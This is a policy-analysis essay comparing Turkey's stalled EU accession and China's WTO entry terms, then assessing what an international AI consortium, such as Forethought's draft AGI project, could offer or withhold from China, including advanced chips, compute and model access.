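Turkey's accession negotiations have been stalled since 2018, with 16 chapters open and one provisionally closed. In its report of 4 November 2026, the Commission found that Turkey had done nothing to fix the flaws in its presidential system or the weak separation between the government and the courts, according to *AB Komisyonu kötü haberi verdi* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The report also focused on the detention of Ekrem İmamoğlu, a leading opposition politician. In *Regarding the European Commission’s 2026 Report on Türkiye* (2026), the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the findings as prejudiced and unfair. In June, the European Parliament had passed a resolution, summarised in its *2025 Commission report on Türkiye*, stating that the accession process could not restart without tangible progress on the rule of law and democracy.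 The vote was 381 to 107, with 171 abstentions.

### The migration agreement of 2016

Ten years earlier, the EU had badly needed Turkey's help to stop people crossing the Aegean Sea to Greece. More than 850,000 people made the crossing from Turkey in 2015, many of them Syrians fleeing the war, and Turkey was sheltering well over two million more. EU governments could not agree on how to share the arrivals.

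On 18 March 2016, Turkey agreed with the EU to take back people who reached the Greek islands irregularly from 20 March onward. For each Syrian returned, the EU would resettle another from Turkey, up to a limit. The EU also promised 3 billion euros for refugees in Turkey and another 3 billion later, and agreed to open another chapter of Turkey's membership negotiations. If Turkey met 72 conditions, its citizens would be able to visit most of the EU without a visa by the end of June.

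Crossings dropped from over a thousand a day early in the year to little more than a hundred in April. The agreement was probably one cause, though the countries north of Greece had also closed their borders that March. Among other things, the EU became less critical of Turkey in return for its help. It had already delayed an unfavourable report until after the Turkish election of November 2015, and it opened two chapters between that December and June 2016, although the rule of law was getting worse.

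The visa offer is the more revealing part because it was a small, separate test of conditionality. The reward was valuable and only months away. Turkey quickly met all but a handful of the 72 conditions, but refused to narrow its terrorism law, which its government was using against opponents. The EU did not give way either, and Turks still need visas in 2026. Despite Turkey's size and the EU's need for its help, its government behaved much as smaller candidates have, adopting the easier reforms and refusing the one that threatened its hold on power.

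The EU's dependence on Turkey brought Turkey money and milder criticism but no clear advance towards membership. The Council of Europe, by contrast, admitted an unreformed Russia because its members feared leaving it out. The EU found that it could buy what it needed from Turkey without admitting the country. A European Parliament (2026) resolution cites the ninth annual report on the refugee fund, from September 2025.

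These separate deals also leave Turkey with less to gain from membership if it can obtain money, trade and a hearing for its concerns without joining. It has had a customs union with the EU since the 1990s, and trade between them now exceeds 200 billion euros a year. The enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said the EU is interested in Turkey as a strategic partner with NATO's second-strongest military, according to the Turkish news report *AB'nin 2026 Türkiye Raporu, 218 milyar avroluk ticaret hacmine dikkat çekti* (2026).

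Vachudova suggests that member states that had stopped wanting enlargement would show it by offering the ruling elites some kind of associate status and easing the pressure for reform. In 2014 she saw no such deal in the Western Balkans. The arrangement with Turkey looks quite like such a deal, even though the Commission still publishes its criticisms every year.

Turkey's bargaining power in 2016 came from its position between Syria and Greece and its ability to police its coast, not from its population. The EU made a comparable bargain in 2023 with Tunisia, which has about 12 million people, so a small country can also have leverage because of its location.

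### How much of the failure size explains

A large state's ability to do well enough without the club, which the size view emphasises, explains little of the failure in Turkey. Turkey did more than 40 per cent of its trade with the EU around 2016, while it accounted for just over 4 per cent of the EU's external trade. Turkey was also large when it carried out the reforms of 2001 to 2004, which shows that a large economy did not in itself stop conditionality from working. Its outside option may have helped it hold out over the Cypriot ports, and later deals with the EU probably improved that option.

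Turkey's size did more harm by making the members reluctant to keep their promise. They worried about Turkey's voting power, its claim on the EU budget and migration, and Turkish reforms could not remove those worries. The French referendum and the open-ended negotiating framework then showed the Turkish government that it might reform and still not be admitted.

Turkey's size can't easily explain why the members became less willing to admit it, because Turkey was already large in 1999, when they made it a candidate. But the promise was easy to make in 1999 because membership was far away. The members didn't have to think seriously about Turkish votes and Turkish farmers until the talks came close, so Turkey's size could have begun to affect their willingness only then. That would also fit the timing of the French amendment.

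Even so, size was probably not the main cause. Cyprus alone could block most progress, public opposition had a large cultural element, and the AKP had less reason to reform once it controlled the state. Poland's admission shows that members can accept a large newcomer. A Turkey with five million people would probably have faced fewer doubts in Paris and Berlin, but it would have had the same dispute with Cyprus and might well have had the same government.

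The members could have dealt with the voting problem by agreeing, before the talks, on a ceiling for any one state's weight in the Council. This would have made Turkish entry easier to accept without demanding more of Turkish courts or generals. It would also have made membership worth less to Turkey, whose government might reasonably have objected that the largest member should have the largest vote.

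## What China accepted to enter the World Trade Organization

In December 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of trade between its members and settles their disputes. Turkey's size had made the EU's members reluctant to admit it, but the WTO's members wanted to sell to China's huge market. They demanded more of China than of any earlier applicant, and it accepted worse terms than any other member had. This is the best evidence that a club can win major concessions from a very large state, although China's economy was then only about an eighth the size of America's.

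### Fifteen years of negotiation

China was one of the original parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty that the WTO later absorbed. The Nationalist government withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland, and the People's Republic stayed outside. According to the official report on the talks, reproduced by the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance office, the People's Republic asked on 10 July 1986 to resume China's old status rather than join as a new member. GATT's members set up a working party in March 1987 to examine the request.

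The killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 stopped the talks for more than two years. The Chinese government then tried to finish them before the WTO began work in January 1995, which would have made China a founding member. The United States and others thought China's offers were too small, and China missed the date. In December 1995 it applied again under the article for new entrants.

WTO entry talks favour the existing members. Any member may bargain separately with the applicant, and the best terms any of them obtains then apply to all members. The applicant lowers its trade barriers without the members lowering theirs. Members also decide by consensus in practice, so a dissatisfied member can hold up entry, much as in the EU.

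China mainly wanted secure access to the American market. Its goods already paid the normal US tariffs, but only because the president renewed them every year, and after 1989 Congress repeatedly tried to block renewal or attach conditions. Without renewal, most Chinese goods would have faced the far higher tariffs set by a 1930 law. WTO membership would give the United States a strong reason to end the yearly decision, since its exporters could otherwise miss out on China's concessions. Membership would also end quotas on Chinese textiles and give China the right to challenge other countries' trade barriers and a say in future rules.

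Some of China's leaders wanted the conditions too. President Jiang Zemin and Premier Zhu Rongji were shrinking and restructuring state companies, and foreign competition pressured managers and officials who resisted. Chinese state media also presented entry as a chance to clean up the country's laws and build impartial courts.

In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji took a generous offer to Washington. President Clinton declined to conclude the deal, and his trade officials published what Zhu had offered, which exposed him to political attack at home. A month later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended the talks. The two governments still reached agreement in November. China agreed, among other things, to cut its tariffs on cars from between 80 and 100 per cent to 25 per cent by 2006 and to let foreign banks serve ordinary Chinese customers within five years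 of entry. In 2000 the US Congress voted to make normal tariff rates on Chinese goods permanent once China joined.

The EU and the remaining members concluded their own talks with China, and it joined on 11 December 2001. China had waited 185 months since its first request, while the median wait for countries that joined between 1995 and 2001 was 71 months.

### Terms that no other member had accepted

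Law professor Julia Ya Qin's *“WTO-Plus” Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (2003) compares China's entry treaty with those of the fifteen other economies that had joined since 1995. Each of the others had a standard text of no more than two pages, with some specific promises in an accompanying report. China's main text ran to 11 pages and incorporated 143 paragraphs from its report. Ten of the other fifteen were also former planned economies, so a communist past can't explain the difference.

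Qin separates "WTO-plus" terms, which require more of China than the general rules do, from "WTO-minus" terms, which give it less protection than other members have. The minus terms are easier to interpret, because hardly anyone in the Chinese government can have wanted them. The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) contains the full text of the terms.

One of the terms China accepted concerns anti-dumping duties, which a country may charge on goods sold abroad for less than at home. A Chinese factory that sold a bicycle for $100 in both China and the United States would not ordinarily be dumping. But the treaty let importing countries disregard Chinese prices and costs unless the producers could clearly show that their industry worked under market conditions. American officials could instead estimate what the bicycle would cost to make in, say, India, and if the estimate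 was $140, they could charge a duty of 40 per cent. This provision was to expire after 15 years.

For 12 years, members could also use a special safeguard, which applied only to China, to restrict imports of a particular Chinese product if those imports were rising fast enough to cause "market disruption". The general rules allow emergency restrictions too, but these normally have to cover imports from every country and require proof of more serious harm. China could not retaliate until a restriction had lasted more than two or three years, depending on how imports had grown. The United States used the safeguard in 2009 to put a 35 per cent tariff on Chinese tyres, and the WTO's judges upheld the measure.

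China also had to submit to a special review every year for eight years, with a final one by the tenth year. Sixteen WTO bodies were to examine its compliance first, followed by the General Council, in which all members sit. Ordinary members face a general review of their trade policy every two to six years, and nobody may use it to enforce obligations. Qin reports that the special review was included mainly because the United States insisted on it.

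The plus terms reached further into how China governed itself. It agreed to:

- let the market set the price of almost all traded goods and services;
- stay out of the commercial decisions of state-owned companies;
- allow every company in China to import and export most goods within three years;
- stop making foreign investment conditional on the transfer of technology;
- enforce only published trade rules, and invite comment before enforcing new ones;
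- translate all its trade rules into English, French or Spanish within 90 days;
- let companies appeal to a court against official decisions on trade.

Qin thought some of the terms on publishing, explaining and translating China's rules were unrealistic. More than twenty national bodies could issue rules, as could provincial assemblies and governments, and it might take months just to collect the local ones. She thought China was almost certain to breach some of these terms.

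The official documents contain no explanation of why China needed its own set of rules. The only reason Qin finds is the size of China's economy. China was already the sixth-largest trading nation, and the big trading powers feared competition from its producers and wanted access to its market. Elsewhere, the members mentioned China's "significant size" and rapid growth, but only as grounds for denying it some of the concessions that developing countries normally get.

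Qin objects that rules for a single country create different classes of member. A later chapter, *The WTO-Plus Obligations*, disagrees, arguing that every applicant negotiates its own terms and that these can't be the same for every newcomer while WTO law is still developing. That defence suits the plus terms, which other countries might one day adopt. It is less convincing for the minus terms, since an anti-dumping rule about one country's prices doesn't develop the general law.

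These terms are strong evidence against the claim that a great power will join only as an equal. China had asked to return as an original party to the 1947 trade agreement and had hoped to be a founding member of the WTO. It got neither, though the preamble recalled its part in that agreement, and it accepted terms that discriminated against it by name. But once it joined, it had the same vote as any other member, and the most openly discriminatory terms had an end date, so a government that cared about rank could present them as temporary.

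The two kinds of term also differ as evidence about leverage. The minus terms resemble the reduced farm payments that the eastern candidates accepted from the EU. They were plainly concessions, but they changed how other countries could treat China without requiring it to change its own institutions. The plus terms did require domestic change, but Jiang and Zhu wanted much of it anyway. The average Chinese tariff had fallen from about 43 per cent in 1992 to about 15 per cent by 2001, before any accession commitments bound China. We can't tell how much the prospect of membership contributed to that fall.

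### Whether large markets pay more to join

China's terms alone can't show whether larger applicants usually face harsher ones. *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) examined the tariff promises of 18 new members, product by product, using six-digit customs codes. The countries whose markets were worth more to existing members had to open them further.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if a large home market only helped an applicant do without membership, and so get milder terms. A large market also gives the members more reason to hold out for concessions. Suppose a cut in the car tariff would earn their exporters $1 billion a year in a large country and $5 million in a small one. A year of hard bargaining may be worth officials' time for the large country but not for the small one.

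The sample includes only countries that joined, so it leaves out any large state that found the terms unacceptable and stayed out. The result therefore shows that big markets made larger concessions when they did enter, but not how often a big market would refuse the terms.

Harsh terms may also bring larger rewards. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, sorted entries to the GATT and WTO into early, automatic and rigorous ones. Some governments joined within days and liberalised nothing, while others spent more than a decade changing their policies. Allee and Scalera found that the states with the most rigorous entries gained most from membership. Part of what looks like adoption cost may therefore benefit the country, even if particular companies and officials lose. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that expects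 a large gain will accept a longer and harder negotiation.

In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf (2017) used a duration model to estimate how various factors change the time a country takes to join. They conclude that political ties to the members matter more than the gains from trade. The entry rules are vague enough for members to admit an ally whose economy is far from open. China was not an ally of the leading members and could not expect such favour, so its harsh terms may partly reflect politics as well as its size.

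### What China changed after entry

Most of China's obligations began only on entry or later. The WTO therefore admitted China on promises, as the Council of Europe had admitted Russia, but WTO members had a way to respond if China broke its promises. A member can bring a case before a panel of judges and, if it wins and China does not comply, raise its own trade barriers against China by an equivalent amount.

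China began by rewriting its laws. Clarke (2003), in *China's Legal System and the WTO*, expected that WTO obligations would bind Chinese courts and officials only once China had passed domestic laws to apply them, so this step mattered. The Chinese government says it revised more than 2,300 national laws and regulations, while local governments changed or abolished some 190,000 measures. These totals say nothing about how important the changes were. Some results are easier to check:

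| Promise or ruling | What China did |
|---|---|
| Cut tariffs | Reduced the average from about 15 per cent in 2001 to just under 10 per cent by 2010 |
| Let all companies trade abroad by December 2004 | Changed the law from July 2004, ahead of time |
| Translate trade rules within 90 days | Fell behind in the first year |
| Rulings on export limits for raw materials (2012) and rare earths (2014) | Lifted the limits within about a year of each ruling |
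| Ruling on foreign card-payment companies (2012) | Licensed the first foreign network in 2020 |
| Ruling on imported books and films (2010) | Let in more foreign films but kept control over who imports them |

In the raw materials case, China complied with a ruling that made it give up a policy it had defended. Ordinary WTO members may tax their exports, but China had promised to give up nearly all such taxes, a promise Qin (2012) examines in *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties*. China argued that the taxes protected the environment and conserved scarce minerals. The judges held that it could not use the general environmental exception to escape this promise. China then removed the taxes, though it has since restricted rare-earth exports through licences, which it justifies on security grounds.

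The ruling on books and films threatened China's censorship system, which was more important to the government. China allowed only state companies to import books and films, which helped it to censor them. Qin concluded that compliance would mean restructuring the censorship system, and that China was apparently not prepared to do this. In 2012 China reached a settlement with the United States that raised the yearly quota for the main category of foreign films from 20 to 34 and gave Hollywood studios a larger share of ticket sales, but left the censors' power intact.

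China's record after entry is therefore better on tariffs and trade barriers than on control of information. Even when China lost a case, it could limit the consequences by delaying compliance. For example, by the time foreign card companies got their licences, Chinese payment firms dominated the market.

The special yearly review was weaker in practice than on paper. During the first one, in 2002, China refused to give written answers to questions about market access from the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada. It said the treaty did not require written answers and that the review overburdened its staff. Qin notes that the review ended without a conclusion on compliance or a recommendation to China.

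### Two accounts of the record

The US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that conducts American trade policy, reports to Congress each year on China's compliance. When it announced its report for 2024, USTR (2025) judged that after 23 years of membership China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach". The concerns in the latest edition, the *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (USTR, March 2026), include industrial plans, subsidies, state-owned companies and technology transfer. They also include the translation of new rules and public comment on them, both of which China promised nearly a quarter of a century earlier.

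The office has since collected evidence for its next report. USTR's *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) set a deadline of 17 September. In early October a senior American trade official accused China of seeking global dominance in entire industries while keeping its non-market system, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

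An earlier edition, quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, blamed most of the harm China does to other members on its state-led economy, and much less on breaches of existing WTO rules. If so, China could keep most of its specific promises and still disappoint the countries that admitted it. Their negotiators had expected membership to move China towards a market economy, but the treaty could bind it only to particular acts.

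China did promise to stay out of the commercial decisions of state companies, so some of this behaviour may break its terms, but that would be hard to prove. A foreign government would have to show that officials or Party committees had told a company what to buy, when a state bank's cheap loan or a manager's hope of promotion might have had the same effect without any instruction. Tariffs are much easier to monitor because the rates are published.

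The Chinese government maintains that it has fulfilled its commitments and opened more service industries than it promised to. Since 2023 its commerce ministry has also published a yearly report on American compliance (MOFCOM, 2025), in which it accuses the United States of bullying and of double standards on industrial policy. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, relays the ministry's demand that Washington drop its "reciprocal tariffs". These reports are little evidence of China's own conduct, but parts of the complaint are well founded. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs the United States had put on Chinese goods from 2018 broke the rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

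The two sides also disagree about whether the members kept a promise to China. Many Chinese officials took the 15-year limit on the special anti-dumping rule to mean that other countries would treat China as a market economy from December 2016. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* finds no such commitment in the text, which provides only for one sub-paragraph to expire. The United States still uses prices from other countries in anti-dumping cases, and the EU wrote a new law that allows it to do so when it finds serious distortions. China brought a case against the EU but let it lapse in 2020 without a published ruling. Whichever side is legally right, a Chinese negotiator today has a reason to ask for much clearer wording about when temporary discrimination ends.

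### Trade status and human rights, 1993–94

While the WTO talks were under way, the United States tried to use trade to change China's treatment of its citizens. In May 1993 Clinton renewed normal tariffs for a year but ordered that the next renewal depend on human rights. China had to keep an agreement on goods made by prisoners and let certain people emigrate. It also had to make "overall significant progress" in other areas, including foreign broadcasting, the treatment of Tibet and the release of political prisoners.

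China made limited concessions, mainly on emigration and prison goods, but did not loosen political control. When Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, visited Beijing in March 1994, the police had just detained several dissidents. American companies lobbied hard against revoking China's trade status. In May Clinton acknowledged that China had not made the progress he had asked for, but he renewed the status and ended its link to human rights.

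Clinton's human rights conditions are the most useful comparison with WTO entry because the same two countries were bargaining over some of the same trade in the same decade. China's size can't explain why it refused one set of terms and accepted the other, but three other things differed. The human rights conditions affected the Communist Party's hold on power. They came as a threat to take away something China already had, with no new reward. And carrying out the threat would have hurt Americans, who sold China almost $9 billion of goods in 1993 and bought more than $31 billion, so China had good reason to doubt that Clinton would do it.

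Members lost much less by keeping China out of the WTO, because trade continued under the yearly renewals during the talks. They could wait for better terms, which made the threat of exclusion credible in a way that the 1993 threat was not. When the United States made normal tariffs permanent, Congress could no longer use the yearly vote as a threat.

### The missile regime and the Pacific trade pact

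In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, the suppliers' arrangement that Russia had joined in steps. China had promised in 2000 not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it had published export controls with a list that closely followed the regime's. The members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it. The United States in particular doubted that China enforced its controls, and continued to penalise Chinese companies for sales to countries such as Iran.

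China is still outside the regime. Its application shows that it was willing, at least on paper, to adopt rules that other states had written on a sensitive subject. But it is hard to attribute this to the offer of membership, since China had begun making such promises in the early 1990s in exchange for relief from American sanctions and permission to launch American satellites. Membership by itself offered little more than information and standing, because the regime does not oblige its members to sell each other technology, so China could accept being refused.

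China's September 2021 application to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, is a closer parallel to its WTO entry. The pact's twelve members include Japan, Canada, Australia, Vietnam and, since December 2024, Britain. Its rules cover several subjects on which the WTO terms disappointed China's critics, such as subsidies to state-owned companies, the free movement of data and the right to form independent trade unions. Applicants must show that they can meet these standards and have kept their earlier trade commitments, and all the members must agree to admit them.

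The members have not tested China by opening entry talks with it. By the end of 2025 they had begun talks with Costa Rica and Uruguay, both of which applied after China. At their meeting that November they named four other countries, not including China, that might follow in 2026. Taiwan had applied six days after China, which makes either application awkward to take up. Several members also remembered that China had restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods in 2020 during a political quarrel.

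While it waited, China began testing some rules of this type in 2023, including rules on data and customs procedures, in the Shanghai free-trade zone and a few others. This may show that even the possibility of membership has some influence. But the trials left out the hardest subjects, and officials who wanted reform could have had domestic reasons for running them.

The CPTPP's members have never presented China with terms, so the pact is not a case of China refusing conditions, and nobody knows which ones it would accept. Joining would bring China only a modest benefit, however, because it already has trade agreements with most of the members and would not gain better access to the United States.

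### Why the WTO terms worked

The four episodes differ in several ways at once:

| Episode | Main demand | What was at stake for China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO entry, 1986–2001 | Open markets and trade laws | Secure access to nearly all major markets | Accepted, and carried out in part |
| Human rights conditions, 1993–94 | Looser political control | Normal American tariffs for another year | Largely refused; United States gave way |
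| Missile regime, from 2004 | Strict export controls | Information and standing | Rules adopted, entry withheld |
| Pacific trade pact, from 2021 | Limits on state firms; free data and unions | Somewhat better access to a few markets | No talks by the end of 2025 |

China badly wanted permanent, equal treatment in the American, European and Japanese markets together, and only the WTO could offer it. In the earlier notation, China's outside option, O, was much worse than membership, M, even though it was a huge country. The missile regime and the Pacific pact had much less to offer.

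Support from powerful people in the Chinese government also mattered. Zhu's reforms made the terms easier to accept politically, and he could use a foreign treaty as an argument against ministries that wanted protection. Yet his April 1999 offer drew so much criticism that this support can't have been secure. If Clinton's treatment of that offer had weakened Zhu a little more, the deal might have failed for reasons unrelated to its value to China.

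What China did after entry probably depended most on whether a demand was economic or political. It obeyed rulings on minerals but avoided the full effect of the one on books and films, even though the promises were in the same treaty. But economic demands can become political. State-owned companies let the Party hand out jobs and direct investment, so a rule that really kept officials out of the companies' decisions would reduce the Party's power. A government might sign such a rule because it is hard to enforce.

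China's smaller size in 2001 is the hardest factor to weigh. At market exchange rates, it produced about 4 per cent of world output in 2001 and about 17 per cent in 2024, and its economy grew from an eighth the size of America's to nearly two thirds. In 2001 it still needed foreign customers, investment and technology to develop, and other countries could replace most of what it sold. Many countries now depend on Chinese suppliers for goods they can't quickly get elsewhere, so China can hurt those that exclude it.

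A promise of market access like the WTO's would be worth less to China today because China already has most of what it gained by joining. It would also be harder to believe, since the United States has raised tariffs against China despite its membership. Growth has still not made China self-sufficient in everything, as American controls on advanced chips have shown.

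## What an AI consortium could offer or withhold from China

To influence China, an AI consortium would need to offer something as valuable as the secure market access that drew China into the World Trade Organization. Neither the Chinese nor the American government has proposed that China join such a body, so the only proposed terms come from researchers and company heads. What each country could withhold is clearer, because both already restrict supplies that the other's industry needs.

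### A consortium modelled on a satellite network

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. It includes a draft treaty, though the author calls the note a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

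Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

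China could join later, under rules the founders had written. The author assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Leaving Taiwan out is a drawback because its company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

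A late entrant would have very little power under these rules. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent, the founders would have 67 per cent between them, just over two-thirds, so if they agreed they could amend the treaty against China's vote. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model and be able to shut down the project's data centres, to guard against an American takeover, but China would have neither safeguard.

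The plan treats countries differently according to what they agree to do:

| Status | Main conditions | What the country gets |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Invest, and train the largest models only with the project's approval and oversight | Votes, profits in proportion to investment, the right to buy advanced chips, and everything in the next row |
| Outsider in good standing | Train no such models without permission, and do not attack members | Access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty |
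| Any other outsider | None | No AI-related trade with members |

The most demanding condition, giving up independent frontier training, is almost the same in the first two rows. China could therefore get most of the benefits without joining, and membership would mainly add chips, money and votes that the founders could override. Most of the plan's leverage comes from the threat to cut off trade, so it resembles the human rights conditions of 1993 more than China's entry into the WTO. China would be giving something up to keep trade it already has.

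The treaty would be provisional. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. China might hope for a larger share at that point, but by then the founders could control the technology under negotiation.

### What the heads of AI companies have proposed

Company heads have suggested looser arrangements. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The governments made no binding commitments.

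*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a fuller plan in September. Independent evaluators would first work inside the leading companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in this order.

For the last step he describes four levels of agreement, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* summarises. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Governments could also agree to test models before release, or to limit how fast AI can improve itself. The hardest would be a substantial slowdown of all AI development, or even a pause.

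These would be agreements between rivals, and Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties on missile numbers. China would accept the same limits as the United States rather than apply to join a group. It would avoid the loss of status that comes with taking another state's rules, but membership could not serve as a reward.

Amodei wants to keep pressure on China while seeking its agreement. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he called for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", to sell China no advanced chips and to stop its companies copying American models. In November, Amodei (2026) again combined coordination on safety with firm export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan therefore does not offer China chips, the main material benefit of joining Forethought's project.

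Some researchers defend this kind of pressure as a way to reach a deal. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Salib (2026) thinks, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

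As with the EU's conditions, a threat of this kind works only if the pressure stops once China complies. Salib's mutual deal could meet that test. Amodei's plan would probably not, because he wants to keep the export controls whether or not China complies. China might still accept limits that it wanted for its own safety.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, makes a related criticism using a formal model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the other country sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint stops when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that persuading Chinese leaders of the danger could matter more than restricting their chip supply.

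### What China could replace

A consortium's leverage over China depends on how quickly China could make for itself whatever the consortium withheld. The table gives rough judgements, some better supported than others.

| What the members could offer or withhold | Could China replace it? | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Partly | Probably several years for the best ones |
| Computing capacity | Partly, with more but weaker chips | Limited by its chip production |
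| Access to leading models | Yes, with a delay | Months to about a year |
| Foreign markets for AI | Partly | It already has customers outside the West |
| Safety methods | Mostly | Soon after publication |
| Limits on American AI | No | Only by agreement |

### Advanced chips

American controls already prevent China from buying the best chips, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round these controls (BIS 2026).

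Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

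The rule came into force on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule will probably hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to a news report, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

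Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) advises companies to work out whether existing operations need authorisation within 90 days. American officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the government can still relax the rule for particular customers. A consortium could use such licences as a reward.

China may value that reward less than its shortage of chips suggests. NDTV reports that the Trump administration was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, but that the Chinese government avoided these chips to develop its own industry. Forethought's plan would let members buy the H100 "or better", which would include the H200. China was thus reluctant to take something similar to the proposed reward even without having to give up frontier training.

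Chinese companies and their government may want different things. A company that needs to train a model this year would rather rent good chips in Malaysia than wait for Huawei to improve. The government can accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a supplier that might cut it off later. A consortium would bargain with the government, so it would have less leverage than the companies' eagerness for American chips suggests.

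China remains well behind in making advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the best ones. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it. The government aimed to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Reliable mass production would presumably take longer. Chips are therefore still a source of leverage, but threatening to withhold them also encourages China to end that leverage by learning to make its own.

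### Computing power and the gap between models

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that estimate, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

China's lag behind the United States is a different measurement from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, though people sometimes confuse the two. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to run. Many well-known Chinese models are open-weight, but Chinese companies also keep some models closed, and American companies publish some of theirs.

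The difference in computing power is much larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American labs have about sixteen times as much as the leading Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese rivals, also calls the democracies' lead substantial. Based on past trends, IFP would expect the American advantage in computing power to put American models about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

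These figures allow a rough estimate of what chips are worth to China. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. Chinese labs would fall about three months further behind if the November rule halved their computing power, and would gain about three months if a consortium sold them enough chips to double it. By the same arithmetic, training runs three to ten times larger, like those in Forethought's plan, would add between five and eleven months to the members' lead.

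This assumes that past trends continue and that a lab's total computing power matters in the same way as the size of one training run. Even so, it suggests that moderate changes in chip supply would only modestly affect the quality of Chinese models. They could have a larger effect on how many copies of these models China can run at once, which matters for selling AI abroad and using it in research.

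Access to American models may be worth about as much to China as chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without the chance to learn from these models, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to prevent copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the useful data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways round the new safeguards. ChinaTalk points out that customers who use a model to write software can still see its code and actions, which rivals can train on.

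Forethought's plan would give outsiders in good standing access to the project's models, and this kind of access is one of the ways Chinese companies have been catching up. The members could safely offer it if those companies had really stopped training frontier models. If some had continued in secret, the access would help them with the training they were being rewarded for stopping.

### Markets for Chinese AI

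The threat to close markets would affect China unevenly. The nine founders include several of the world's richest economies, but Chinese companies already compete elsewhere, often on price. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, prompting the Americans to prepare a counteroffer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes many users moving from American models to cheaper Chinese ones.

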